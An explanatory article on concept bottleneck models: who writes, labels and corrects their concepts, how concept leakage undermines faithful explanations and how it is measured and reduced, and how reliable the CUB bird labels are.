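# Who writes the concepts in concept bottleneck models, and what the choice does to faithfulness

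## What is a concept bottleneck model, and who supplies its concepts?

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an input on a fixed list of named attributes, or concepts, and then predicts the answer from those scores alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "striped chest" and "white throat", and the answer is a species. For a knee X-ray, they might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the answer is a grade of arthritis. The design is attractive because a person can read the scores and correct any that are wrong.

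Attribute-based classifiers for faces and animals date from at least 2009, but neural networks that learned to predict answers directly from pixels soon overtook them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks and gave it its present name. Much of the later research uses one collection of bird photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which holds 11,788 pictures of 200 species. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on these models and found CUB in 72 of them.

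### The two parts

Each input x has k recorded concept labels, c, and a correct answer, y. The concept predictor g maps x to k concept scores, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f maps those scores to an answer, so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)), and x affects ŷ only through ĉ. Scores may be soft (probabilities between 0 and 1) or hard (rounded to 0 or 1). The label predictor is often a single linear layer, which gives each concept one weight per class.

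In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a model small enough to follow by hand. It uses six concepts to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow. Suppose the concept predictor misses the striped chest in a photograph of a Savannah sparrow. The scores and weights below are invented for illustration, and positive weights favour Savannah.

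| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.1 | +3 | +0.3 |
| White throat | 0.9 | +1 | +0.9 |
| Crested head | 0.1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
| Warm-coloured chest | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| Plain sides | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to −0.7. The logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, gives about 0.33 for Savannah, so the model answers "Le Conte's". The table is also the explanation of that answer, and a birder can see that its first row is wrong.

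### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes, which differ in what the label predictor sees while it learns.

In independent training, the label predictor f learns from the recorded concept labels c, and g learns separately to predict c. As a result, f is trained on exact zeros and ones and receives g's imperfect scores only once the model is in use.

Sequential training fits g first, in the same way, and then fits f on g's output. f can therefore adapt to g's usual mistakes, for instance by putting less weight on a concept that g detects badly.

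Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

where i runs over training examples and j over concepts, L_Y penalises wrong answers and L_C penalises wrong concept scores. The constant λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches zero the model turns into an ordinary network with no concepts to speak of, and as λ grows very large it approaches the sequential version. The label predictor now receives scores that are themselves shifting to make its task easier. This tends to help accuracy, but it also gives g a reason to slip information about the answer into the concept scores, the problem known as leakage.

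### The results of 2020

Koh and colleagues ran all three regimes on CUB, with 112 concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade the disease. The knee task was to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3, so its errors are root mean square errors (RMSE) in grade units. The knee concepts are on a separate standardised scale.

| Model | Species error, CUB | Concept error, CUB | Grade RMSE, knees | Concept RMSE, knees |
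|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

An ordinary network has no concept scores, so its concept errors come from linear probes, simple predictors fitted afterwards to its internal activations.

On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two training methods. The claim that these models perform about as well as ordinary networks was therefore fair for X-rays but slightly overstated for birds.

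On average, each bird concept is absent about nine times as often as it is present, so a detector that always output "absent" would be right on roughly 90% of the labels. The small concept errors are therefore less informative than the F1 score, which balances missed concepts against false alarms. The F1 score is 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes.

### Correcting a concept

Intervening on a model means replacing one or more of its predicted scores with values from outside the model and recomputing the answer. If S is the set of corrected concepts, f receives the supplied values for S and the model's own scores for the rest. In the sparrow example, the birder changes "striped chest" from 0.1 to 1. Its contribution rises from 0.3 to 3, the total rises from −0.7 to 2.0, and the probability of Savannah rises from 0.33 to about 0.88. The photograph, the weights and the other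 five scores do not change.

A correction can also switch a concept off. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes an image that the model misclassified as "barbershop", largely because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the image showed no such sign. Setting that concept's activation to zero corrected the classification.

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by using the recorded concept labels in place of a human expert's corrections. On the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected. Independent models gained most, as expected, since their label predictors had learned from true concept values. A joint knee model with λ set too low got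 slightly worse when given the true values. Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never erred and relied on labels shared by every bird of a species.

Which concept to ask about matters too, because each answer takes a person's time. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) ranked concepts by how unsure the model was of each one and how much its value would change the prediction, minus a penalty for the effort of asking. With five questions per example, this method improved accuracy by 5–10% over competing methods on birds, knees and chest X-rays.

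*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduces a common variant that learns two vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model passes the label predictor a blend of the two, weighted by the concept's predicted probability. An intervention sets that probability to 1 or 0, so the label predictor receives only one of the vectors.

### Three jobs that need not fall to the same person

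Supplying the concepts can mean any of three jobs: writing the vocabulary, labeling each example with it, or correcting the concept scores once the model is in use. If the vocabulary lacks a concept, the model loses a distinction it may need, and later corrections cannot restore it. A wrong label introduces an error into the concept predictor's training, whereas a wrong correction affects only one answer.

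The phrase "human concepts" hides the fact that different people chose CUB's concepts and labeled its photographs. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took their 312 attributes from an online bird identification tool, then had crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk label the photographs. Crowd workers can also supply the concepts. Koh and colleagues describe a 2015 system in which Cheng and Bernstein asked workers how the two examples in a pair differed, then used the replies as concepts for tasks such as telling honest reviews from deceptive ones.

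A language model can do all three jobs when the inputs are text. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), ChatGPT extended a human-written concept list, filled in missing labels and acted as the corrector. In one restaurant review, its corrections fixed the final rating, but a human had to fix a concept that ChatGPT had originally mislabelled. A model that does both the labelling and the correcting is likely to repeat its own labelling mistakes.

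For images, vision-language models (VLMs), which relate pictures to text, do this work. Skirzyński and colleagues tested several setups on computer-drawn robots whose true concepts they knew. In some, CLIP, a VLM that measures how well a text fits an image, chose or labelled the concepts. They also compared two correctors, a simulated expert and a language model that could read images, each right about 80% of the time. They used two concept lists, the one that truly determined the robot's type and one that annotators might write after seeing a limited sample of robots. Across both lists, the simulated expert's corrections gave a plain bottleneck model 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would bring, while the language model's gave it 11%. The language model's mistakes clustered on whether the robot had knees, the concept on which the predictor most needed correction, so average accuracy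 is a poor guide to how useful a corrector is.

Real people also make mistakes when correcting concepts. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 crowd workers to label CUB photographs with probabilities and fed the replies to trained models as corrections. Some corrections fixed a wrong answer, and others made a right answer wrong. Bogani and colleagues asked 363 online participants to judge whether emails were fraudulent. Accuracy was 76% without help, 81% when participants saw only the model's answer, 83% when they also saw its concepts, and 83% when they could edit those concepts too. The differences among the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. Across this study and a second one on the sparrows, the team found benefits only where the task felt hard, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively used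 the controls.

The table gives one example of each combination.

| Who | Writes the vocabulary | Labels examples | Corrects at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Clinical signs of knee arthritis, in Koh and colleagues | Radiologists reading the same X-rays | A radiologist overruling a false bone spur, a case Koh and colleagues imagine |
| Crowd worker | Differences between paired examples, in Cheng and Bernstein's system | Bird attributes, in Wah and colleagues | Bird attributes with probabilities, in Collins and colleagues |
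| Language model | Extra concepts for restaurant reviews, in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* | Missing labels for the same reviews | ChatGPT overruling the model's concepts on a review |
| VLM | Single words ranked by CLIP, in Skirzyński and colleagues | Robot parts labelled by CLIP | An image-reading language model checking robot parts |

Different concepts also require different levels of expertise. Chauhan and colleagues note that a non-expert can spot a fracture or a support device on a chest X-ray, but recognizing an enlarged heart requires a nurse or physician, and some findings require a radiologist.

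### What it takes for the explanation to be faithful

When a model displays "yellow belly: 0.95" as a reason for its answer, a reader will normally assume that the score is correct (the bird has a yellow belly), that it is grounded (the score is based on the belly), and that the label predictor used only the fact that the belly is yellow, not any other information encoded in the score. An explanation is fully faithful only if all three assumptions hold, and each can fail separately.

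Three hypothetical models score whether a bird has a yellow belly, and each has a different flaw. The first was trained on photographs in which yellow-bellied birds nearly always sat among green leaves, and its score depends on the leaves. It is correct on similar photographs, but the score collapses when the bird is on a telephone wire. The second model's score does depend on the belly, but it is around 0.95 for one species and 0.80 for another. Both scores mean "present", but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. The third model also uses the belly and passes on only a 0 or a 1, but its training labels called pale yellow "white", so it reports "absent" for a pale yellow bird. Its answer does depend on the stated concept, but the concept's value is wrong.

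Concept accuracy, the usual measure, checks only whether the score is correct. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model relying on spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy if the validation images share the same skew. Changing the background is one way to look for poor grounding. They pasted birds of each species onto their own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. Concept error was about 7%, roughly double the figure on ordinary photographs. This suggests that the detectors relied partly on the backgrounds, though concepts may simply be harder to detect in cut-out birds. The bottleneck models still made fewer species errors than the ordinary network (48–50% against 63%).

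Checking how the label predictor uses the scores requires a different test. Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's own concept scores to 0 or 1 and fed them back in as if they were corrections. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept counts as present or absent, so if the label predictor used only that information, its accuracy should barely change. On the robot concepts that AI models had chosen or labelled, accuracy fell about as much as it did when the true values were fed in. For the plain bottleneck model with CLIP's labels, the drop averaged about 15 percentage points.

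## What is concept leakage, and how is it measured?

Concept leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the answer beyond what the true values of the concepts provide. The yellow-belly score that differed between two species is an example.

Two bird species, A and B, are equally common, and every bird of either species has a yellow belly, so knowing that a bird's belly is yellow doesn't help tell them apart. The concept predictor outputs a "yellow belly" score of 0.9 for every A and 0.7 for every B, and the label predictor predicts "A" when the score is above 0.8 and "B" when it is below.

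| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| True value of "yellow belly" | 1 | 1 |
| Concept score | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Model's answer | A | B |
| Answer after a person sets the score to 1 | A | A |

This model is perfect by the usual measures. It names every species correctly, and its concept accuracy is also 100% because both scores round to "present". But a yellow belly can't be the reason for either answer, since both species have one. If a birder confirms that a B has a yellow belly and raises its score to 1, the model changes its answer to A. Doing this for every bird would lower species accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though every correction was true.

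Information theory lets us measure leakage in bits. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the species before anyone looks at the concepts, which is 1 bit for two equally common species. The mutual information I(c; y) is how much of that uncertainty knowing c removes. The true concept removes none of it, so I(c; y) = 0, but the score removes all of it, so I(ĉ; y) = 1 and the whole bit is leakage.

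Trained networks can fail in the same way. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models on computer-drawn shapes. The models differed only in λ, the weight on the concept loss, and both got every concept and every answer right. When the team replaced all the concept scores with true values, the model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a label predictor trained on true values, but the model with λ = 0.01 did 67 percentage points worse.

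### How the extra information gets in

The earliest explanation was joint training, under which the model benefits from lowering B's score from 0.9 to 0.7 because this helps separate the species and adds only a little to the concept loss. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, argued that this was why concept scores held information beyond the concepts. They also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. The score for a wing concept depended on the entire bird, under both independent and joint training, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg. They cautioned that saliency methods may not suit these models. The maps are also more relevant to grounding than to leakage, since a score can depend on the wrong pixels and still hold no information beyond "present" or "absent".

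Training the two stages separately does not prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then used "is a four" and "is a five" as the only two concepts. Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. A label predictor trained sequentially on the two predicted scores still did so with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

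The soft score causes the leakage. A predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", and some digits look more like a 4 than others do. The "is a four" score correlated at −0.72 with the images' main axis of variation, and that axis alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In another of their tests, on synthetic data with three concepts, accuracy was 74.5% with the true concept values, 95.9% with the predicted scores, and 99.3% with the raw inputs. When the team squeezed the predicted scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 89.5%. This change to the output layer made the concepts seem less useful, although their true relation to the answer stayed the same.

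An incomplete concept set makes leakage more likely. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a joint model to predict whether at least two of three random numbers were positive, but gave it concept labels for only two of the numbers. Those two determine the answer when they have the same sign, and otherwise both answers are equally likely, so the two concepts support at most 75% accuracy. The model exceeded 90% because each of its two concept scores also carried information about the third number.

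Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of leakage. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the model has learned to encode information about spread in its tumour-grade score, a clinician who corrects the grade also alters that information, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade.

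Scores can also carry information about one another. In a version of the three-number task where the model had labels for all three concepts, each number's score still predicted the signs of the others somewhat better than chance, although the numbers were independent. This duplication can help a model by letting one score make up for a mistake in another, but correcting one concept then leaves traces of its old value in the other scores.

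Some designs deliberately let information bypass the named concepts. A side channel gives the label predictor a second input, so the prediction becomes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is a set of unlabelled activations. Mahinpei and colleagues added one unlabelled unit to the model that lacked the third number, hoping it would capture the missing concept. Across repeated runs, the unit did not reliably capture that concept, and it sometimes also carried information about the two named concepts.

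Concept embedding models (CEMs), which pass a vector for each concept to the label predictor, leave even more room for leakage. The concept loss applies only to the probability that the model derives from the vectors, so the vectors can also carry any other information that improves the label prediction. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier results on CUB in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left CEMs' task accuracy essentially unchanged. In their own experiments, stronger concept training made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the others.

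For ordinary bottleneck models, they tested several causes of leakage separately. Raising λ reduced leakage, though never to zero. Removing concepts from the vocabulary increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear label predictor increased it in seven of nine comparisons where the true rule was not linear, because training pushed information that the linear layer could not express into the concept scores. The layer's weights are still easy to read on such tasks, but the concept scores they multiply become harder to trust.

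### What the measures catch and what they miss

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as conditional mutual information:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

One measure of concept leakage is the uncertainty about the answer y that remains given the true concepts c, minus the uncertainty that remains given both c and the model's concept scores ĉ. To estimate it, researchers train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict y from c and ĉ together, then compare how much probability each gives to the right answers.

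They tested the measure on synthetic data in which they controlled how much hidden information entered the scores. When they reduced the hidden information, the estimates fell in nearly every configuration. Some estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be, and random forests produced many of these. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. They did not test the measure on a real dataset.

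Parisini and colleagues use two scores. Concept-task leakage (CTL) asks how much more one concept score reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) )

Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) )

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a model's overall figure is the average over its concepts or pairs. To check the measures, the team recorded how far accuracy fell short when they replaced all the concept scores with true values. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and on CUB it was 0.72. ICL was usually less closely correlated with the shortfall. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, had a correlation of only 0.44 on CUB and also gave high values to models with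 hard scores and no apparent leakage.

Applying the formulas to a few invented cases with two equally common species shows where they go wrong.

| Case | I(y; ĉ \| c), in bits | Average CTL |
|---|---|---|
| Both species have yellow bellies, scored 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus a black cap that only A has and the model scores correctly | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two concepts are always present and each scores 0.9 or 0.7 at random; the two scores match for A and differ for B | 1 | 0 |
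| Scores equal the true values, but the label predictor also sees the image | 0 | 0 |
| Only A has a yellow belly and the scores are right, but one recorded label in ten is wrong | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The black cap determines the species, so H(y | c) and the conditional measure are both zero, even though the belly score still separates A from B. Parisini and colleagues found that a label predictor trained on true values of the full CUB concept list reached 100% accuracy. On that version of the dataset, the conditional measure should therefore be close to zero for any model, even if its individual scores leak heavily.

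CTL does detect the black-cap case. But it is computed from one score at a time, so it misses a code that the label predictor can read only by combining two scores. ICL misses that code too, because the two scores are independent of each other.

Neither approach detects when a label predictor bypasses the concept scores. On their robot benchmark, with one training run per design, Skirzyński and colleagues measured a CTL of 0.052 for a plain bottleneck model, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.002 for an energy-based model. Lower is better, but the energy-based model's score is misleading because that model predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts.

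The mislabelled bellies in the last row are wrongly counted as leakage because both measures treat the recorded labels as the truth. If crowd workers make random mistakes and the network still learns the real colour of the belly, its score is more informative than the label, and the difference counts as leakage. A leakage figure therefore depends partly on who did the labelling. The same is true of the LEAK score, which *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses for models with machine-made labels.

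A simpler check is to intervene by having a person supply correct concept values. If accuracy falls, the label predictor was probably relying on something else in the scores. But a rise in accuracy does not prove that the scores are free of leakage. Developers often train CEMs with random interventions, and Parisini and colleagues found that some of these models, including ones trained on CUB, had learned to put more information about the label into the vector that a correct intervention would select. Intervening on these models then improves accuracy partly because it passes the leaked information to the label predictor.

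### Removing leakage, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. In the yellow-belly example, rounding removes the gap between 0.9 and 0.7, and accuracy drops to 50%, the most the concept alone can support.

Researchers disagree about whether hard scores eliminate leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as leak-free by construction, whereas Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless hard concepts can carry information about the answer. Part of the disagreement comes from how the label predictor is trained. Parisini and colleagues train it on true concept values, so it cannot learn to exploit patterns in the concept predictor's mistakes, though those patterns can still exist. If B had scored 0.4, rounding would give 1 for A and 0 for B, and a label predictor trained on the rounded scores could separate the species again. This leakage would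 at least be visible, because every B would count as a concept error.

Hard scores also lose legitimate information, such as how strongly one concept suggests another. Makonnen and colleagues describe a 2022 design by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez that tries to recover some of it. The model predicts hard concepts in sequence, and each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. An extra set of hard units forms an explicit side channel for information the named concepts lack. When a person corrects one concept, a sampling procedure computes what the correction implies for the others. Sequential prediction is slow, and a later design by Vandenhirtz and colleagues replaced it.

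An explicit side channel keeps the unnamed information separate, so a developer can test how much the answer depends on it, but this does not make the information identifiable. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may rely so heavily on such a channel that it becomes equivalent to an ordinary network.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead change the training objective. They argue that the usual concept loss requires each internal score to contain its concept but never requires it to contain nothing else. In principle, a score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss. Their "minimal" model adds a penalty for anything in the score that the concept's true value cannot predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is in effect

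γ Σⱼ ( zⱼ − mⱼ )²

where zⱼ is the internal score before conversion to a probability, mⱼ is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The scores for A and B in the example would both move towards +3. Training also adds random noise to each score, which makes small differences harder to use. An intervention then has a natural value to insert, +3 or −3. In ordinary models that work with unconverted scores, a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite score, so users insert a high value from the observed range.

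To test the method, the team left some attributes out of the vocabulary and measured how much the internal scores reduced uncertainty about them, beyond the reduction from the named concepts. The table lists this as "hidden information". For MPI3D, a set of object images, the task was to name the object's shape. For CUB, the team drew the vocabulary from 12 randomly chosen attribute groups and left out the other 15.

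| Model | MPI3D, hidden information | MPI3D, task accuracy | CUB, hidden information | CUB, task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Plain bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| CEM | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Hard concepts predicted in sequence | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal model, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
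| Minimal model, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the plain bottleneck identified almost every shape correctly, but its accuracy fell to about 25% when the concept scores could carry only information about their concepts. Most of its success came from information missing from its explanations. The hard model still had hidden information in its internal activations because it rounds the scores afterwards, but the label predictor could not use that information.

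On CUB the differences are much smaller. The reduction is from 3.8% to 2.4%, and the reported error ranges overlap. The strongest penalty lowered task accuracy by about four points, while concept accuracy barely changed, from 96.3% to 95.8%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied images and that developers must tune γ. With a low or medium penalty, their models gained more from interventions than the alternatives did on CUB and on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images. On a set of animal photographs where all the models had little hidden information, the methods performed almost identically.

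### The argument for keeping some leakage

All these remedies reduce accuracy when the vocabulary lacks something the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this is normal, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every attribute a future task will require. If the image contains information about the answer that the concepts omit, written I(y; x | c) > 0, a model that uses only the concepts cannot match one that also uses the rest of the image.

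He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part c̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a remainder rᵢ that it leaves alone. Sufficiency requires the remainders together to hold the information missing from the vocabulary:

I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

Localisation requires the part that an intervention changes to add as much about the answer as the true concept would:

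I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means all the other concepts. In the yellow-belly example, a model could store "present" in one number and the difference between A and B in another. A birder who confirms the yellow belly would set the first number to 1 and leave the second unchanged, so the model would still classify a B as a B.

To encourage this arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong answers when all concepts have their true values. He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency under certain assumptions, one of which is that interventions are already localised. He hypothesises that localisation arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and it is simpler to use the concept value that an intervention supplies than to encode the same concept again elsewhere.

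His main example uses CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts, plus a side channel of 500 unlabelled units. With the additional loss, this leaky model reached 73.3% task accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without a side channel. Both models predicted concepts about equally well, and the leaky model gained more from interventions. He then compared the five largest weights in each model's label predictor for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0.

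These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but they are weaker evidence that the displayed concepts explain the answers. Comparing the five largest weights leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. The side channel evidently matters too, since the leaky model with several corrected concepts beat the independent model with all of them corrected. Much of the accuracy that makes the leaky model attractive therefore comes from information a reader cannot inspect.

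Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete vocabulary cannot fully explain its predictions either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. However, the concepts in a leak-free model account for its answer, even a wrong one, though they may be inadequate for the task, whereas the same concepts in a leaky model may account for only part of its answer.

Critics also worry about safety, because leaked information can include accidental patterns in the training data, such as a background that happens to accompany a species. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that these shortcuts are a serious concern but sees them as a general problem of neural networks. He also acknowledges evidence that leakage can make interventions much less effective on data unlike the training set. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that well-controlled leakage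 about the answer can be useful when concepts are missing, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

Parisini and colleagues advise training several label predictors, from linear to complex, on the true concept values before building a concept-based model. If none is accurate enough and no further concept labels are available, they conclude that the task is unsuitable for such a model with that dataset. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that this rule would exclude most realistic tasks.

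## How reliable are the human labels in the standard datasets?

Concept accuracy and most leakage measures compare a model's scores with recorded concept labels, so errors in the labels distort both. CUB has two sets of these labels. Crowd workers with no expertise in birds produced the first, and researchers later derived the second from it by majority vote. Bottleneck models usually learn from the second set.

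### From one worker's answer to a label for a whole species

Each photograph in the original dataset has 312 instance-level attribute labels, meaning that they describe the individual bird in that photograph. A single crowd worker provided each label, marking the attribute as present or absent and rating their certainty on a four-level scale from "not observable" to "definitely".

Koh and colleagues found the workers' labels for the bird photographs too noisy to use directly. Some attributes are hard to tell apart. For example, one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous, a reddish brown. The researchers therefore took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph received the label "black wings". The researchers then dropped every concept present in fewer than ten species, which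 left 112 of the 312 concepts. The resulting labels are class-level, so all photographs of a species have the same 112 values.

Majority voting corrects independent mistakes well. CUB has about 59 photographs per species. If a concept is the same in all of them and each worker independently has a 20% chance of getting it wrong, the chance that most of the 59 workers get it wrong is less than one in a million.

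It does nothing about real differences between photographs. Let q be the share of a species' photographs that truly show the concept, and let ε be each worker's chance of a mistake. The expected share of "present" votes is

q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε

If ε is below one half, this exceeds one half exactly when q does. With enough votes, the species gets the label "present" if q is above one half and "absent" if it is below. The share of photographs with a wrong label is then the smaller of q and 1 − q, and adding more votes doesn't reduce it.

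Suppose 40 photographs of a species show males with a black cap and 19 show females with a brown one. Even if workers labelled every photograph correctly, the majority vote would be "black cap", and all 19 females would get the wrong label. Koh and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions for sex, age and hidden body parts, but consider the approximation mostly true for this dataset.

When a body part is hidden in some photographs, the majority vote can wrongly add a label or remove one. If a species' black legs are visible in 40 of its 59 photographs, the other 19 also get the label "black legs", although no legs are visible in them. If the legs are visible in only 25, "black legs" loses the vote, and those 25 photographs are labelled wrongly. Overlapping colour names can also cause errors. A species whose votes split evenly between "red belly" and "rufous belly" may get neither label.

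### Birds that look unlike the rest of their species

The case for voting is that models do badly without it. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared models trained on CUB with and without voting and found that voting greatly reduced species errors. Without it, correcting concepts chosen at random, or the ones the model was least sure of, did not reduce species errors at all. Even when the researchers used the true labels to pick out the model's worst concept mistakes, species errors began to rise again after about ten corrections.

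They also argued that voting is unfair to minorities, using the black tern as an example. Most photographs of this species show black underparts, but some show white ones. A model trained on voted labels identifies a white-bellied tern correctly when it wrongly reports black underparts, and it may name another species if it reports white ones. A birder who corrects "black" to "white" can therefore cause the model to misidentify the bird.

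Shin and colleagues extend the argument to people. Suppose a model predicts occupations from photographs, race is one of its concepts, and most physicians in the data are white. After voting, the model could identify an Asian man as a physician only by first classifying him as white. They concede the case is somewhat exaggerated. Their evidence is mainly one species and a thought experiment, so it shows how the harm could arise but not how many birds in CUB it affects.

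A related problem arises when people correct concepts they cannot see. In their simulated interventions, Koh and colleagues set a concept to 0 whenever the photograph did not show the relevant body part. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model already had every concept right. The corrections should have changed nothing, but species errors rose to more than seven times their original level. The label predictor had learned that black terns have black wings, so it treated a 0 for a tern with hidden wings as "not black", when the person only meant "cannot tell".

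### How far the two sets of bird labels disagree

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (preprint, October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues compared the class-level labels with the workers' original labels for the same 112 concepts. The two sets agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers had rated "definitely", about 55% of the total, raised agreement to just 84%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that hesitant guesses explain little of the mismatch.

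If 80% of the class-level labels are "absent", as Shin and colleagues' figure for CUB suggests, the workers could have come close to 82% agreement with them by marking every attribute "absent".

In 64–65% of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present but the class-level label is "absent". Together, these figures give a rough breakdown of 1,000 image–concept pairs.

| | Worker marked "present" | Worker marked "absent" |
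|---|---|---|
| Class-level label "present" | 135 | 65 |
| Class-level label "absent" | 115 | 685 |

On this estimate, the vote removes nearly half of the concepts that workers reported seeing. About a third of the class-level "present" labels conflict with what the worker who looked at the photograph reported.

The workers who labelled the photographs may have made mistakes. One photograph in the audit shows only a bird's head, yet the worker marked concepts for its body and tail. Such errors limit what the 82% figure can show. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model which follows the evidence in each photograph should match the class-level labels only about 82% of the time, so the many models that reach 95% must be recognising the species and filling in its typical concepts.

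The argument is right about the direction, but 82% is not a firm limit. If every disagreement were a worker's mistake, the class-level labels would be correct and an accurate detector could score 100%. Filtering by certainty does not rule this out, since a worker can be certain and still choose "red" where others choose "rufous". The audit's results suggest that some of the disagreements are mistakes. Plain bottleneck models trained on workers' labels matched 84% of the class-level labels but only 80% of the workers' labels for new photographs, as expected if training averages out some individual mistakes. Differences in sex, age and visibility still keep the true limit below 100%.

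Saralajew and colleagues next tested how well the concepts alone can identify a bird by giving classifiers the workers' labels for each photograph, without the photograph. The best of three types, a small neural network, identified the right species 37.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, and published bottleneck models often exceed 70%. Class-level labels would be useless for this test because each species has a unique list of values, so a lookup table would be right every time.

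Accuracy can exceed the 37.5% reference point for legitimate reasons. The classifiers used labels that contain mistakes, and cleaner labels would probably support higher accuracy. A yes-or-no label also omits detail that an image model can use, such as the exact length of a beak. But the gap between 37.5% and 70% or more is wide enough to raise the question of what else the models are using.

### Where the rest of the accuracy comes from

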